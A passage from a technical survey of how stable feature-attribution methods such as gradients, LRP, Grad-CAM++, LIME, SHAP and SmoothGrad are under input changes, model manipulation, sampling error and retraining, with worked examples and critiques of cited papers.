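The general theorem assumes that the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Training determines the model's slopes along the surface but does not constrain its slopes in directions off the surface. If the surface has $k$ dimensions and the input has $D$, then for any target map there is a model that agrees exactly with the original on the data and has a gradient map within a mean squared error of $k/D$ of the target. The bound assumes that slopes and target scores are rescaled to be at most 0.5 in size. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a 30-dimensional surface would give a bound of about 0.01. Anders and colleagues prove the same result for gradient times input and the ε-rule of LRP.

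The theorem does not show that an ordinary network can learn such a model, so experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 tested this. Copies of existing networks were trained to keep the original outputs while producing maps in the shape of the number 42. On test images, the structural similarity between the maps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The mean squared error in the predicted probabilities was about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network could manipulate the maps from the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients together.

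They fix this by keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data surface. In the loan example, this gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both the original and the manipulated model, so gender is again the most important feature. For images, they have to estimate the surface's directions. They used neighbouring images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a separately trained network for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 version took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the computation needed for larger datasets such as ImageNet as a challenge. The resulting attribution maps were considerably harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted them directly.

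The projection may have a drawback similar to that of conditional removal. If the data surface is curved, its tangent directions change as the input moves, and the projected map changes with them. For data on a circle of radius 0.1, the linear model $f=x_1$ has a constant gradient, but its projected map changes by about 10 times the distance moved. Anders and colleagues changed the model in their experiments, not the input, so they did not measure how large this effect is on real images.

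### Methods that are not linear in the model

If an attribution method is linear, reversing the sign of the model reverses the sign of every score. Several methods fail this test. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU. For $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x=1$, it gives $x$ a score of 1, but for $-f$ it gives 0 instead of −1. Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part of its final sum. If that sum is (2, −1), the map is (2, 0), and reversing the model gives (0, 1) instead of (−2, 0).

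Layer-wise relevance propagation divides by a sum of contributions. In a single layer, if no constant is added to the denominator, the division cancels and the result is linear in the model. Anders and colleagues mostly used a variant that passes relevance only through positive weights, and this variant is not linear. At (1, 1), it gives $2x_1+x_2$ the map (2, 1) and $x_2-x_1$ the map (0, 0), because the second model's output is zero. These maps add up to (2, 1), but the sum of the models, $x_1+2x_2$, has the map (1, 2).

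The table compares these properties with the average ranks from the benchmark, where 1 is the most stable of eleven methods. It describes each method's ideal form, with unlimited samples and signed scores.

| Method | Linear in the model | Bounded | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Yes | Yes | 2.50 |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | Yes | 2.63 |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | 4.38 |
| Gradient | Yes | No | 5.63 |
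| Occlusion | Yes | Yes | 6.00 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | No | 6.88 |
| Gradient times input | Yes | No | 7.50 |
| LIME | Yes, if the superpixels are fixed | Yes | 9.88 |

Linearity does not predict the ranking. Grad-CAM and AttnLRP are both nonlinear, yet Grad-CAM was more stable than the gradient on six of the eight backbones, and AttnLRP was more stable than the gradient on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation. Some nonlinear steps, such as taking the positive part or the absolute value, cannot make a map less stable in absolute terms because they never increase the distance between two maps. Others, such as dividing by a number close to zero, can increase that distance greatly.

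Boundedness does not predict the ranking either, since the four bounded methods range from first to last. The theory limits the largest raw change in a map, whereas the benchmark adds random noise and probably measures relative change, so this result does not contradict the theory. A fairer test would make the same small change to a model for every method, record how much the model's outputs change at the altered inputs, and compare the raw changes in the methods' maps. If boundedness matters, a change like the added sine wave should alter the gradient map far more than the occlusion map.

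## Division, normalisation and ranking

Gradient smoothness, locality and linearity all concern how a method gets information from the model. Instability can also arise later, when the method divides one quantity by another or when someone rescales or sorts the finished scores. These steps can turn a negligible change into a large one even if the model is perfectly smooth.

### Small denominators

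When the denominator of $a/b$ changes by a small amount $\Delta b$, the ratio changes by about $a\,\Delta b/b^2$, so halving the denominator quadruples this change. In this table the numerator is 1 and the denominator always falls by 0.01.

| Denominator before | Denominator after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 33 | 50 |
| 0.005 | −0.005 | 200 | −200 |

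Layer-wise relevance propagation contains a ratio of this kind. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 to share between two inputs that contributed 1.01 and −1. The contributions add up to 0.01, so the inputs receive 101 and −100. If the first contribution rises to 1.02, they receive 51 and −50. The ε-rule with a constant of 0.1 gives 9.2 and −9.1 before the change and 8.5 and −8.3 after it. These scores are much steadier, but they add up to 0.09 and 0.17 instead of 1, so most of the relevance is lost.

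Rescaling a finished map is also a division. If two maps $a$ and $b$ are scaled to length 1, the distance between them becomes at most

$$\frac{2\,\|a-b\|}{\|a\|+\|b\|}$$

The maps (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are only 0.0014 apart, but after scaling they are 1.41 apart.

Stretching a map to run from 0 to 1 divides its scores by their range instead, which magnifies changes in flat maps. Suppose a map's scores are spread evenly between 0.455 and 0.545, and noise moves each one up or down by 0.01. The change is 2% of the map's length before stretching and 19% after.

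The map in the example has a sparseness of 0.03 on a Gini-type scale, about the same as the RISE maps of Nishankar and colleagues, whereas an evenly spread map that runs from 0 to 1 has a sparseness of 0.33. Sparseness was therefore probably measured on unstretched RISE maps. If stability was too, RISE's first place may depend partly on the lack of stretching. Stretching would also cancel any change that raises all the scores equally, so it is unclear where RISE would rank if its maps were stretched.

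### When a top-k list can change

Sorting turns a small difference in scores into a difference in position. Let $\phi_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th highest score in a map, and suppose that a perturbation moves no score by more than $\eta$. The top-$k$ list cannot change if

$$\phi_{(k)}-\phi_{(k+1)}>2\eta$$

The left-hand side is the margin. The factor of 2 is needed because the lowest score on the list can fall by $\eta$ while the highest score off it rises by $\eta$. The list does not change if the map moves by a Euclidean distance of less than the margin divided by $\sqrt2$. A map with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore keeps its top-$k$ list for every input change smaller than the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$.

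The house-price map (10, 3, 2, 1) has a top-2 margin of 1, so its top-2 list stays the same as long as no score moves by 0.5 or more. If two scores move by 0.6, with rooms falling to 2.4 and garden size rising to 2.6, garden size takes second place. The top-1 margin is 7, so floor area stays first unless a score moves by at least 3.5.

Margins in images are usually tiny. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and if their scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, neighbouring ranks are 0.00002 apart. Lowering each of the top 1,000 scores by 0.02 and raising each of the next 1,000 by 0.02 replaces the entire top-1,000 list, although the map changes by only 0.7% of its length. This may partly explain why random noise left less than 30% overlap in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments while the maps kept their overall shape.

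### Shifts between neighbouring pixels

Top-$k$ overlap also ignores where the new pixels are. If a thin line of highlighted pixels shifts one position to the right, the overlap can fall to zero, but a viewer would hardly notice. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that the usual metrics therefore make attribution methods look more fragile than they are.

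Their alternative, LENS, counts a top pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel within $w$ positions of it in each direction. In one photograph of a flower, an attack reduced the top-1,000 overlap for integrated gradients to 0.14. Allowing shifts of two pixels raised this to 0.40 or 0.62, depending on which map's pixels they counted. They also propose a diversified list of top pixels, which they build by repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring pixel and excluding its neighbours. With this list and the same allowance, the two overlaps for the flower were 0.95 and 0.93.

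The table shows their results for random noise on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 networks.

| Training | Method | Top-k overlap | Within 3 pixels | Within 3 pixels, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Normal | DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Normal | Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial | Gradient | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial | DeepLIFT | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
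| Adversarial | Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

On the normally trained network, the gradient is the most stable of the three methods by top-$k$ overlap and the least stable by the diversified measure. The differences on the diversified measure are small, but the reversal shows that sorting and matching pixels can affect how methods rank.

The higher scores are weaker evidence of stability than they appear. Allowing shifts can only raise a score, and it raises the scores of unrelated maps too. With shifts of up to three pixels allowed, each top pixel has a 7 by 7 window. If 1,000 top pixels are scattered at random over a 224 by 224 image, their windows cover about 62% of it, so two unrelated maps would score about 0.62 by chance, compared with 0.02 by ordinary overlap. The chance score is lower if the top pixels cluster on one object, and higher for the diversified list, whose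 windows overlap less. Kamath and colleagues would need to report the chance score for their own maps to show how much of the improvement reflects stability.

They also asked people to compare maps from before and after a perturbation, and report that 70.37% of responses agreed with LENS and 29.63% with top-$k$ overlap. These percentages match 19 and 8 responses out of 27, or a multiple of those numbers. The 70.37% includes people who thought the maps differed but found both relevant to the image, so it does not show that most people saw no change. A three-pixel shift rarely matters when the map is used to locate a flower, but it could matter for the edge of a tumour.

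### The weights of Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ has the clearest case of a dangerous denominator. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, designed it to keep small objects from fading. In their example, three feature maps respond at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions, so Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ before adding up the positive gradients:

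$$w_k=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{Y''}{2Y''+s_k\,Y'''}$$

$Y$ is the class score, $Y''$ and $Y'''$ are its second and third derivatives with respect to the activation $A^k_{ij}$, and $s_k$ is the sum of all activations in feature map $k$. The denominator is zero when its two terms cancel.

Computing third derivatives is awkward, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues define $Y$ as the exponential of the network's raw score. If only linear and ReLU layers follow the feature map, the higher derivatives are then proportional to powers of the raw score's first gradient, $g$, at that position. The coefficient simplifies to

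$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{g^2}{2g^2+s_k\,g^3}=\frac{1}{2+s_k\,g}$$

Lerma and Lucas (2022) report in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that most implementations they found use this version. Its denominator is zero when $s_kg=-2$. The table shows the effect of a 1% rise in the gradient around that point, from 0.0199 to 0.0201.

| Sum of activations | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | Contribution to the weight before | Contribution after |
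|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.00499 | 0.00501 |
| −100 | 100 | −100 | 1.99 | −2.01 |

The division makes the method more stable when the sum is positive, because the contribution changes by at most half as much as the gradient. But if the sum is negative, the same tiny change reverses a huge contribution.

The position of this danger point is arbitrary. Lerma and Lucas note that $\exp(\lambda S)$, where $S$ is the raw score, is as legitimate as $\exp(S)$ for any positive $\lambda$. Using it changes the denominator to $2+\lambda s_kg$, so $\lambda=0.1$ moves the danger point from $s_kg=-2$ to $s_kg=-20$. They also point out that the derivation treats as constants the coefficients, which in fact depend on the activations.

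### Is global attention the trigger?

Nishankar and colleagues blame global attention because it makes each patch affect the class score through a softmax shared with all the other patches. In their account, the third-derivative term therefore sums many contributions of different signs and can cancel the second-derivative term. With windowed attention, the sum would have few terms, so the denominator would stay away from zero.

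They give this prediction in their discussion, next to the scores it explains, and do not claim to have made it before seeing the data. Because their rerun used the same code for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ except for the weights, a missing normalisation step is an unlikely cause of the difference. But they did not report the denominators, so the rerun confirms only the instability, not its cause. The table gives the median max-sensitivity of Grad-CAM++ divided by that of Grad-CAM for each backbone.

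| Backbone | Attention | Ratio of medians | Largest Grad-CAM++ value | Undefined Grad-CAM++ maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swin-B | Windowed | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | Reduced resolution | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| MobileViT | Mixed with convolution | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Global | 8.5 | 523 | 12 |
| MaxViT-S | Global grid | 3.1 | 11.5 | 78 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Global, linear | 0.8 | 23,000 | 16 |
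| EfficientViT-B2 | Global, linear | 1.0 | 70 | 10 |

If the prediction covers only ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S, it is correct that these two have the highest ratios, which would happen by chance one time in 28. If it covers every backbone with global attention, it fails for the typical image on both EfficientViTs, though their extreme values and undefined maps fit it. The MaxViT-S ratio is also uncertain, because its median is based on only 22 images if undefined maps are left out.

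The proposed mechanism has a more serious problem. In the formula, the third derivative is taken at one position, and the sum adds up activations, not derivatives. The sum always covers the whole feature map, however far the attention reaches. ViT-B/16 has more terms only because its grid has 196 positions, compared with 49 for the backbones with a 7 by 7 final grid.

Attention also cannot directly affect most of these derivatives, because the final feature map, used for every backbone except ViT-B/16, comes after the last attention layer. The instability on MaxViT-S therefore cannot come from the derivatives of its attention.

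### What the software computes

The usual shortcut removes the higher derivatives by assuming that only linear and ReLU layers follow the feature map. This assumption is false for ViT-B/16, but the software applies the shortcut anyway. The calculation therefore omits the attention layer's second and third derivatives, and attention can affect the result only through the first gradient and the activations.

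Fernandez's *Source code for torchcam.methods.gradient* also uses powers of the first gradient, but it multiplies the cubed gradient by the activation at each position before summing, so gradients of different signs can cancel. This is closer to the mechanism that Nishankar and colleagues describe, though still without higher derivatives. The code also adds 0.00000001 to the denominator, which does not prevent a negative denominator from being close to zero. The benchmark's main results came from a different library, pytorch-grad-cam, and the rerun used the researchers' own code. If either implementation computes true third derivatives, this objection does not apply to it.

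Small denominators also occur in networks without attention layers. Lerma and Lucas computed the Grad-CAM++ coefficients for 10,000 images on VGG-16, which has no such layers. Most were close to 1/2, but the extremes were −1,398,101 and 559,241. These outliers should not have affected the maps, because Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients. The activations of VGG-16 come from a ReLU and are never negative, so $s_kg$ can equal −2 only if the gradient is negative. The same is true of ResNet-50, but not of ViT-B/16, where the maps use the output of a normalisation layer, which contains negative values.

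Negative activations cannot be the whole explanation, because Swin-B's final features also come from a normalisation layer. How the network turns its features into a class score may also matter. In their standard versions, ResNet-50, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MobileViT average each final feature map and add up the averages with fixed weights. The gradient is then the same at every position, and $s_kg$ equals the feature map's contribution to the class score. Because that score is the sum of hundreds of such contributions, few would be close to −2.

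The other four backbones, which are also the four with undefined maps, do not fit this description. ViT-B/16 uses a classification token, and MaxViT-S and the EfficientViTs have further nonlinear layers before the score. This explanation fits the split better than global attention does, since PVT-v2's attention covers the whole image and its maps are stable. But both explanations were proposed after the results were known, and undefined maps can have another cause. Even with positive weights, negative activations can make a map negative everywhere, and the final ReLU then sets every score to zero.

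Two experiments could settle which explanation is right. The first would run Grad-CAM+ on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM+ is Lerma and Lucas's name for Grad-CAM++ with every coefficient set to 1/2, which removes the division, and on VGG-16 the two methods give nearly the same maps. If small denominators cause the instability, Grad-CAM+ should be stable. The second would train a vision transformer that keeps global attention but classifies from the average of its patches. Grad-CAM++ should remain unstable on this model if Nishankar and colleagues are right, and become stable if the classifier is responsible.

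### Attention weights and their lowest entropy

Softmax also divides, turning each patch's raw attention score $u_i$ into a weight $e^{u_i}/\sum_je^{u_j}$, but this division does not cause instability. Every term in the denominator is positive, so nothing can cancel, and a weight never changes by more than a quarter of the change in its own raw score. Attention weights become unstable when the raw scores change a lot. Suppose two patches have raw scores that differ by $0.1c$, where $c$ reflects the size of the network's weights, and a perturbation reverses the sign of the difference. The first patch's attention falls from 0.525 to 0.475 if $c=1$, but from 0.993 to 0.007 if $c=50$.

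*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* describes this in terms of entropy, $-\sum_ia_i\log a_i$, which measures how evenly the attention weights $a_i$ are spread. Entropy is highest when all patches get equal attention and zero when one patch gets all of it. The paper defines sensitivity as the largest distance an attack can move the attention weights while their entropy stays above the lowest value the layer can reach. According to Proposition 2, sensitivity falls as this minimum rises.

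With two patches and initial weights of (0.5, 0.5), the calculation is simple:

| Lowest possible entropy | Farthest reachable weights | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.42 |
| 0.69 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The proposition holds because a higher minimum restricts the attention weights to a smaller range of values. It does not establish how large an input change is needed to move the weights within that range, so a layer with low entropy can be unstable but need not be. A layer that always spreads its attention evenly would satisfy the proposition perfectly, but it would not highlight any part of the input.

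The paper uses an earlier result to connect the minimum to training. In that result, a lower bound on entropy shrinks exponentially as the weights that produce the raw scores grow. Higher learning rates produce larger weights, so the paper concludes that they make attention less stable, although they make gradient maps more stable. Strictly, a falling lower bound does not prove that the minimum itself falls.

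The experiments support the connection, however. They compared ViT-B/16 networks trained at several learning rates, with 500 images per rate. In the first attention layer, higher rates made the softmax weights less even, and less even weights were more sensitive to attack. The paper then replaced softmax with unnormalised attention, which applies a simple function to the queries and keys (the vectors that softmax attention compares to get its raw scores) and does not divide by a total. When that function was GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, higher learning rates made the attention maps more stable.

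The paper takes this as evidence that normalisation was the obstacle. But removing softmax removes both the division and the exponential, which turns moderate differences in raw scores into extreme differences in attention. The result also depended heavily on the replacement function, and the paper singles out GELU as behaving well among those tested. A cleaner test would keep the replacements that are always positive, such as softplus, and train each network with and without division by the total. If normalisation is the obstacle, only the networks without the division should become more stable at higher learning rates.

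## Random sampling, method settings and retraining

LIME, RISE, SmoothGrad and most SHAP software draw random samples, so they can return different maps for the same input and model. A test that compares the maps for a photograph and a slightly altered copy may therefore measure both the method's response to the alteration and the randomness of its sampling.

### How fast sampling error shrinks

In the earlier product example, $f=x_1x_2$ at (3, 4), the first feature's SHAP score of 6 is the average of 0 (if it is added first) and 12 (if it is added second). A sampler estimates this average from random orders, and a single draw has a standard deviation of 6. With $N$ independent orders, the estimate has a standard deviation of $6/\sqrt N$. That is 0.6 for 100 orders and 0.06 for 10,000, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples.

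Raising $x_1$ to 3.1 raises the exact score to 6.2. If the sampler draws 100 new orders for each input, the two estimates differ by 0.2 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.86, about four times the real change. In general, if $\hat\phi$ is an unbiased sampled map, $\phi$ is the exact map and $V$ is the total variance of the sampled scores, independent runs satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\phi(y)-\hat\phi(x)\|^2=\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|^2+V(x)+V(y)$$

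Rerunning the method on the unchanged input with new seeds gives an estimate of $V(x)$, because the average squared distance between two such runs is $2V(x)$. Rerunning it on the altered input gives an estimate of $V(y)$ in the same way. Subtracting $V(x)$ and $V(y)$ from the expected squared difference between the attributions for the two inputs leaves the square of the change caused by the input. In the example, the expected squared difference is 0.78 and sampling contributes 0.74, so the square of the real change is 0.04.

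Researchers can also use the same random orders for both inputs. If the first feature comes second in 55 of the 100 orders, the estimates are 6.6 and 6.82. Both are too high by about 0.6, but their difference of 0.22 is nearly right. Sharing a seed therefore isolates the effect of changing the input, but it hides the sampling error that a user would notice when rerunning the method with another seed.

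### Does sampling error explain LIME's low rank?

Nishankar and colleagues fixed the random seed in their benchmark. If each call to LIME restarted from that seed, LIME should have used the same masks for the original image and its noisy copies, and most of the sampling error should have cancelled. In that case, sampling error would be a poor explanation for why LIME ranked last.

The cancellation fails if the seed was set only once, at the start of the experiment, because each call then draws different masks. It can also fail if the noise changes the superpixels. If the original has 50 superpixels and the copy has 51, the same random numbers fill a table of a different width, so the masks no longer match.

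LIME's mean scores in the benchmark ranged from 1.27 to 3.18. If the metric divides by the length of the original map, two unrelated maps of equal length would typically score about 1.41. If so, LIME's maps changed about as much as if they were unrelated, which mismatched masks or superpixels could explain. Running LIME on a fixed grid of squares, once with shared masks and once with new ones, would show how much the masks and the superpixels each contribute.

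Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the whole gap between LIME and RISE. Suppose both methods use the same superpixels and the same masks, which keep each superpixel with a probability of one half, and LIME weights all masks equally without a penalty. Let $F_i$ be the model's average output when superpixel $i$ is visible and $\bar F$ its average output over all masks. With many masks, the scores approach

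$$\phi_i^{\text{RISE}}=F_i,\qquad \phi_i^{\text{LIME}}=2(F_i-\bar F)$$

The RISE and LIME maps rank the superpixels in the same order, but only the RISE map includes the constant background $\bar F$. If $\bar F$ is 0.5 and noise raises $F_i$ from 0.52 to 0.53, the RISE score rises by 2% and the LIME score by 50%. Using the same masks for both methods would therefore close the gap in relative stability only if researchers also removed the background from the RISE maps.

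### LIME's settings

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) published the first theoretical analysis of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*. They showed that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's slopes when the model is linear, but that poorly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a linear model has independent features spread evenly from 0 to 1, and LIME sorts each feature into equal bins and weights all samples equally. With many samples, a feature's coefficient is its slope times the difference between its average value inside the input's bin and outside it. The table gives the coefficient for a slope of 1.

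| Number of bins | Feature's value | Average inside the bin | Average outside | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.542 | −0.167 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.625 | 0.458 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With four bins, a step of 0.02 reverses the sign of the coefficient, and with three bins the feature gets a score of zero even though the model depends on it. More samples would not help, because the calculation contains no sampling error.

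Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested settings more broadly in *SAM* and found that many attribution methods for images were highly sensitive to common settings. Even a new random seed could change the explanation. Average accuracy scores over a dataset did not reveal this sensitivity. Attribution maps were less sensitive for classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes, so the effect of a setting depends partly on the model.

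### Measuring whether a ranking is repeatable

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, from August 2026, turns the repeated-seed control into a measure of stability. It runs a method 50 times on an unchanged input and estimates the distribution of each feature's scores. The separation between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

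This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two bell curves of equal width, it is 0.55 if their averages are one standard deviation apart and 0.98 if they are four standard deviations apart. A map is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold.

The paper compared LIME and SHAP on 50 rows from each of four tabular datasets, using the same number of samples for both methods. For a random forest, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's on every row of two datasets, on 96% of rows in the third and on 74% in the fourth. On the first two, SHAP returned nearly identical scores in every run, probably because the tables had so few features that the sample covered every subset of them. This is good evidence that LIME has more sampling error than SHAP on such tables,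 but not that sampling error caused LIME's instability on images.

Separation also depends on the gap between the true scores. In the product example, the two features tie exactly, so $d$ stays at 0 however many samples SHAP uses. A method without randomness gets a separation of 1 for scores of 6.0001 and 6, even though a tiny change to the input could reverse their order.

### When the number of selected features stays fixed

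Some users keep the smallest set of top features whose scores add up to a fraction $\tau$ of the total. The size of this set can change from run to run. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, give a condition under which it rarely does. Let $k$ be the number of features that the rule selects from the expected scores. Suppose the expected total of the top $k$ is at least $\tau+\delta$, and that of the top $k-1$ is at most $\tau-\delta$. Their September 2026 result is that the number stays at $k$ with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the variances of the top $k$ scores satisfy

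$$\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2\le\tfrac12\varepsilon\,\delta^2$$

For expected scores of (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) and $\tau=0.7$, the rule selects two features and $\delta$ is 0.1. If each score has a variance of $0.25/N$, a 95% guarantee requires 2,000 samples. Raising $\tau$ to 0.79 reduces $\delta$ to 0.01 and increases the required number of samples to 200,000.

However, Conti and colleagues make two contradictory assumptions, that the scores are independent and that they always add up to 1. The variance of a sum of independent scores is the sum of their variances, and a constant sum has no variance, so none of the scores could vary. Bounding the variance of each partial total directly would remove the need for independence.

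The proof has another gap, because it adds up the scores in their expected order, whereas the rule sorts the features again in each run. Suppose the expected scores are (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and $\tau$ is 0.5, so the rule should select two features. In a run that gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), both partial totals stay within the proof's margin of 0.16 around their expected values, but the rule selects only the second feature because its score alone exceeds $\tau$. The qualitative conclusion still holds despite both problems. If the expected scores are all different and the margin is positive, the order and therefore the selection become stable as the variances approach zero.

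### Retraining and algorithmic stability

The repeated-seed control can also separate sampling error from the effect of retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (*The Attribution Impossibility*, 2026) did this with KernelSHAP on a small neural network, using a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. They averaged each feature's absolute scores over many inputs and called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. When they reran KernelSHAP 20 times on one network with different background samples of 50 rows, 11% of the pairs were unstable. With 200 rows, this fell to 4%. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable, so sampling error cannot account for most of the disagreement.

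Algorithmic stability is the usual theoretical tool for studying retraining. It measures how much the result of training changes when one training example is replaced. For example, replacing one of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 changes their average by at most $1/n$. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) extends the idea to attribution maps of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one example at a time.

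They define a map's error as its distance from the average map over all possible training sets, and they bound how much this error can change. A map could reverse without changing this error, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are equally far from an average of (0, 0). But the proof also limits how far the network's weights can move, which should limit how far the map can move.

For the plain gradient, the bound is proportional to

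$$\frac{1}{n-1}\,T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $T$ is the number of training steps, $c/t$ is the largest allowed step size at step $t$, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the training loss changes with the weights. The bound for SmoothGrad with noise level $\sigma$ is the same bound multiplied by

$$\Big(\frac{K}{\sigma}\Big)^{1/(\beta c+1)}$$

where $K$ depends on the size of the weights. Ye and Farnia say in their introduction that the bound improves by a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the exponent makes the improvement smaller. For a three-layer network whose weight matrices and inputs have a norm of at most 1, their formula allows $\beta$ to be as high as 90. With $c=0.1$, the exponent is then 0.1, and doubling the noise lowers the bound by only 7%.

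In the same example, $K$ is 0.5, so SmoothGrad's bound is lower than the gradient's only if $\sigma$ exceeds 0.5. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, SmoothGrad's bound grows without limit, even though its map approaches the gradient map. The theorems are therefore consistent with SmoothGrad being more stable under retraining, but they cannot prove it because they give only an upper bound for each method.

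### What smoothing gained and lost in the experiments

Replacing one training example at a time and retraining would have taken too much computation, so Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate halves of the data. This is a much larger change than the one in the theorem. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance between the two networks' maps fell as the noise level rose. Part of that fall may be due to scale, because averaging gradients that partly cancel gives maps with smaller norms.

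They also used measures that depend less on scale. The table compares two ResNet-50 networks, each trained on 500,000 ImageNet photographs, with noise equal to 15% of the pixel range. Structural similarity is 1 for identical maps. Overlap is the number of pixels in both top-500 lists divided by the number in at least one list.

| Method | Similarity, plain | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
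|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.127 | 0.221 |

Smoothing the gradient maps raised the number of top pixels shared by the two networks from about 57 to 109 out of 500, but most of the top pixels still differed. Unrelated maps would share about 5.

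Smoothing can reduce fidelity, by which Ye and Farnia mean closeness to the map before smoothing. They prove that the fidelity error is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of input values. For the three-layer example and a 224 by 224 colour image, this limit is 116 at $\sigma=0.15$. Gradients in that network have length at most 1, so two maps can never be more than 2 apart, and the bound is uninformative here. The bound also does not imply that smoothing must reduce fidelity, since smoothing leaves a linear model's map unchanged. The experiments give better evidence of a reduction, because the measured fidelity error rose with the noise on both datasets. Whether this makes the map less faithful to the model depends on the size of the input change the user is asking about, as the discussion of locality showed.

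### Correlated features and equally good models

Smoothing over inputs cannot resolve disagreements between models that fit the data equally well. For example, when two features are always equal, $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ fit equally well, but their attributions can rank the features in opposite orders, as in the discussion of conditional removal. The random seed may then determine which model training produces.

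Weaker correlation has a weaker version of the same effect. In a linear regression with two standardised features, $n$ examples and noise variance $s^2$, the estimated difference between the coefficients has a variance of about

$$\frac{2s^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. With 1,000 examples and $s=1$, the standard deviation is 0.045 for uncorrelated features and 0.45 at a correlation of 0.99. A true difference of 0.2 would be clear in the first case and easily reversed in the second.

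### The impossibility claim

Caraker and colleagues, who are independent researchers, argue in their May 2026 preprint that correlated features make a fully satisfactory ranking impossible. Their theorem concerns a ranking with three properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher score in a given model.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model.
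- It is complete, meaning that it decides every pair and allows no ties.

The remaining premise, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model scores $j$ higher and another scores $k$ higher. In the proof, a complete ranking must place one of the two features first, say $j$. A stable ranking must then place $j$ first for every model, but a faithful ranking must place $k$ first for the model that scores $k$ higher.

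The argument is valid if a ranking cannot place two features each above the other, a condition the preprint adds in a footnote. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument. But the conclusion is close to a restatement of the premises, since one fixed ranking cannot match two models that disagree. The theorem uses correlation only to specify which features the premise covers, and it does not require the two models to be equally accurate. Its practical importance therefore depends on whether ordinary training produces such pairs of models.

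Caraker and colleagues claim that it does for any data with correlated features, provided that training is random and treats the features alike. The proof of this claim has two weaknesses:

1. It assumes that exact ties have zero probability. The preprint calls its argument for this informal, and its own simplified model of gradient boosting predicts ties in 60% of runs for a given pair in a group of five features. A weaker assumption would be enough, namely that ties are not certain.
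2. It concludes that each order occurs half the time. This requires the data to treat the two features alike as well, so that swapping them changes nothing. Correlation does not ensure that.

Their experiments confirm that the second condition matters. The table shows how often two features swapped order between trained models, depending on their correlation and the difference between their true coefficients.

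| Correlation | No difference | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
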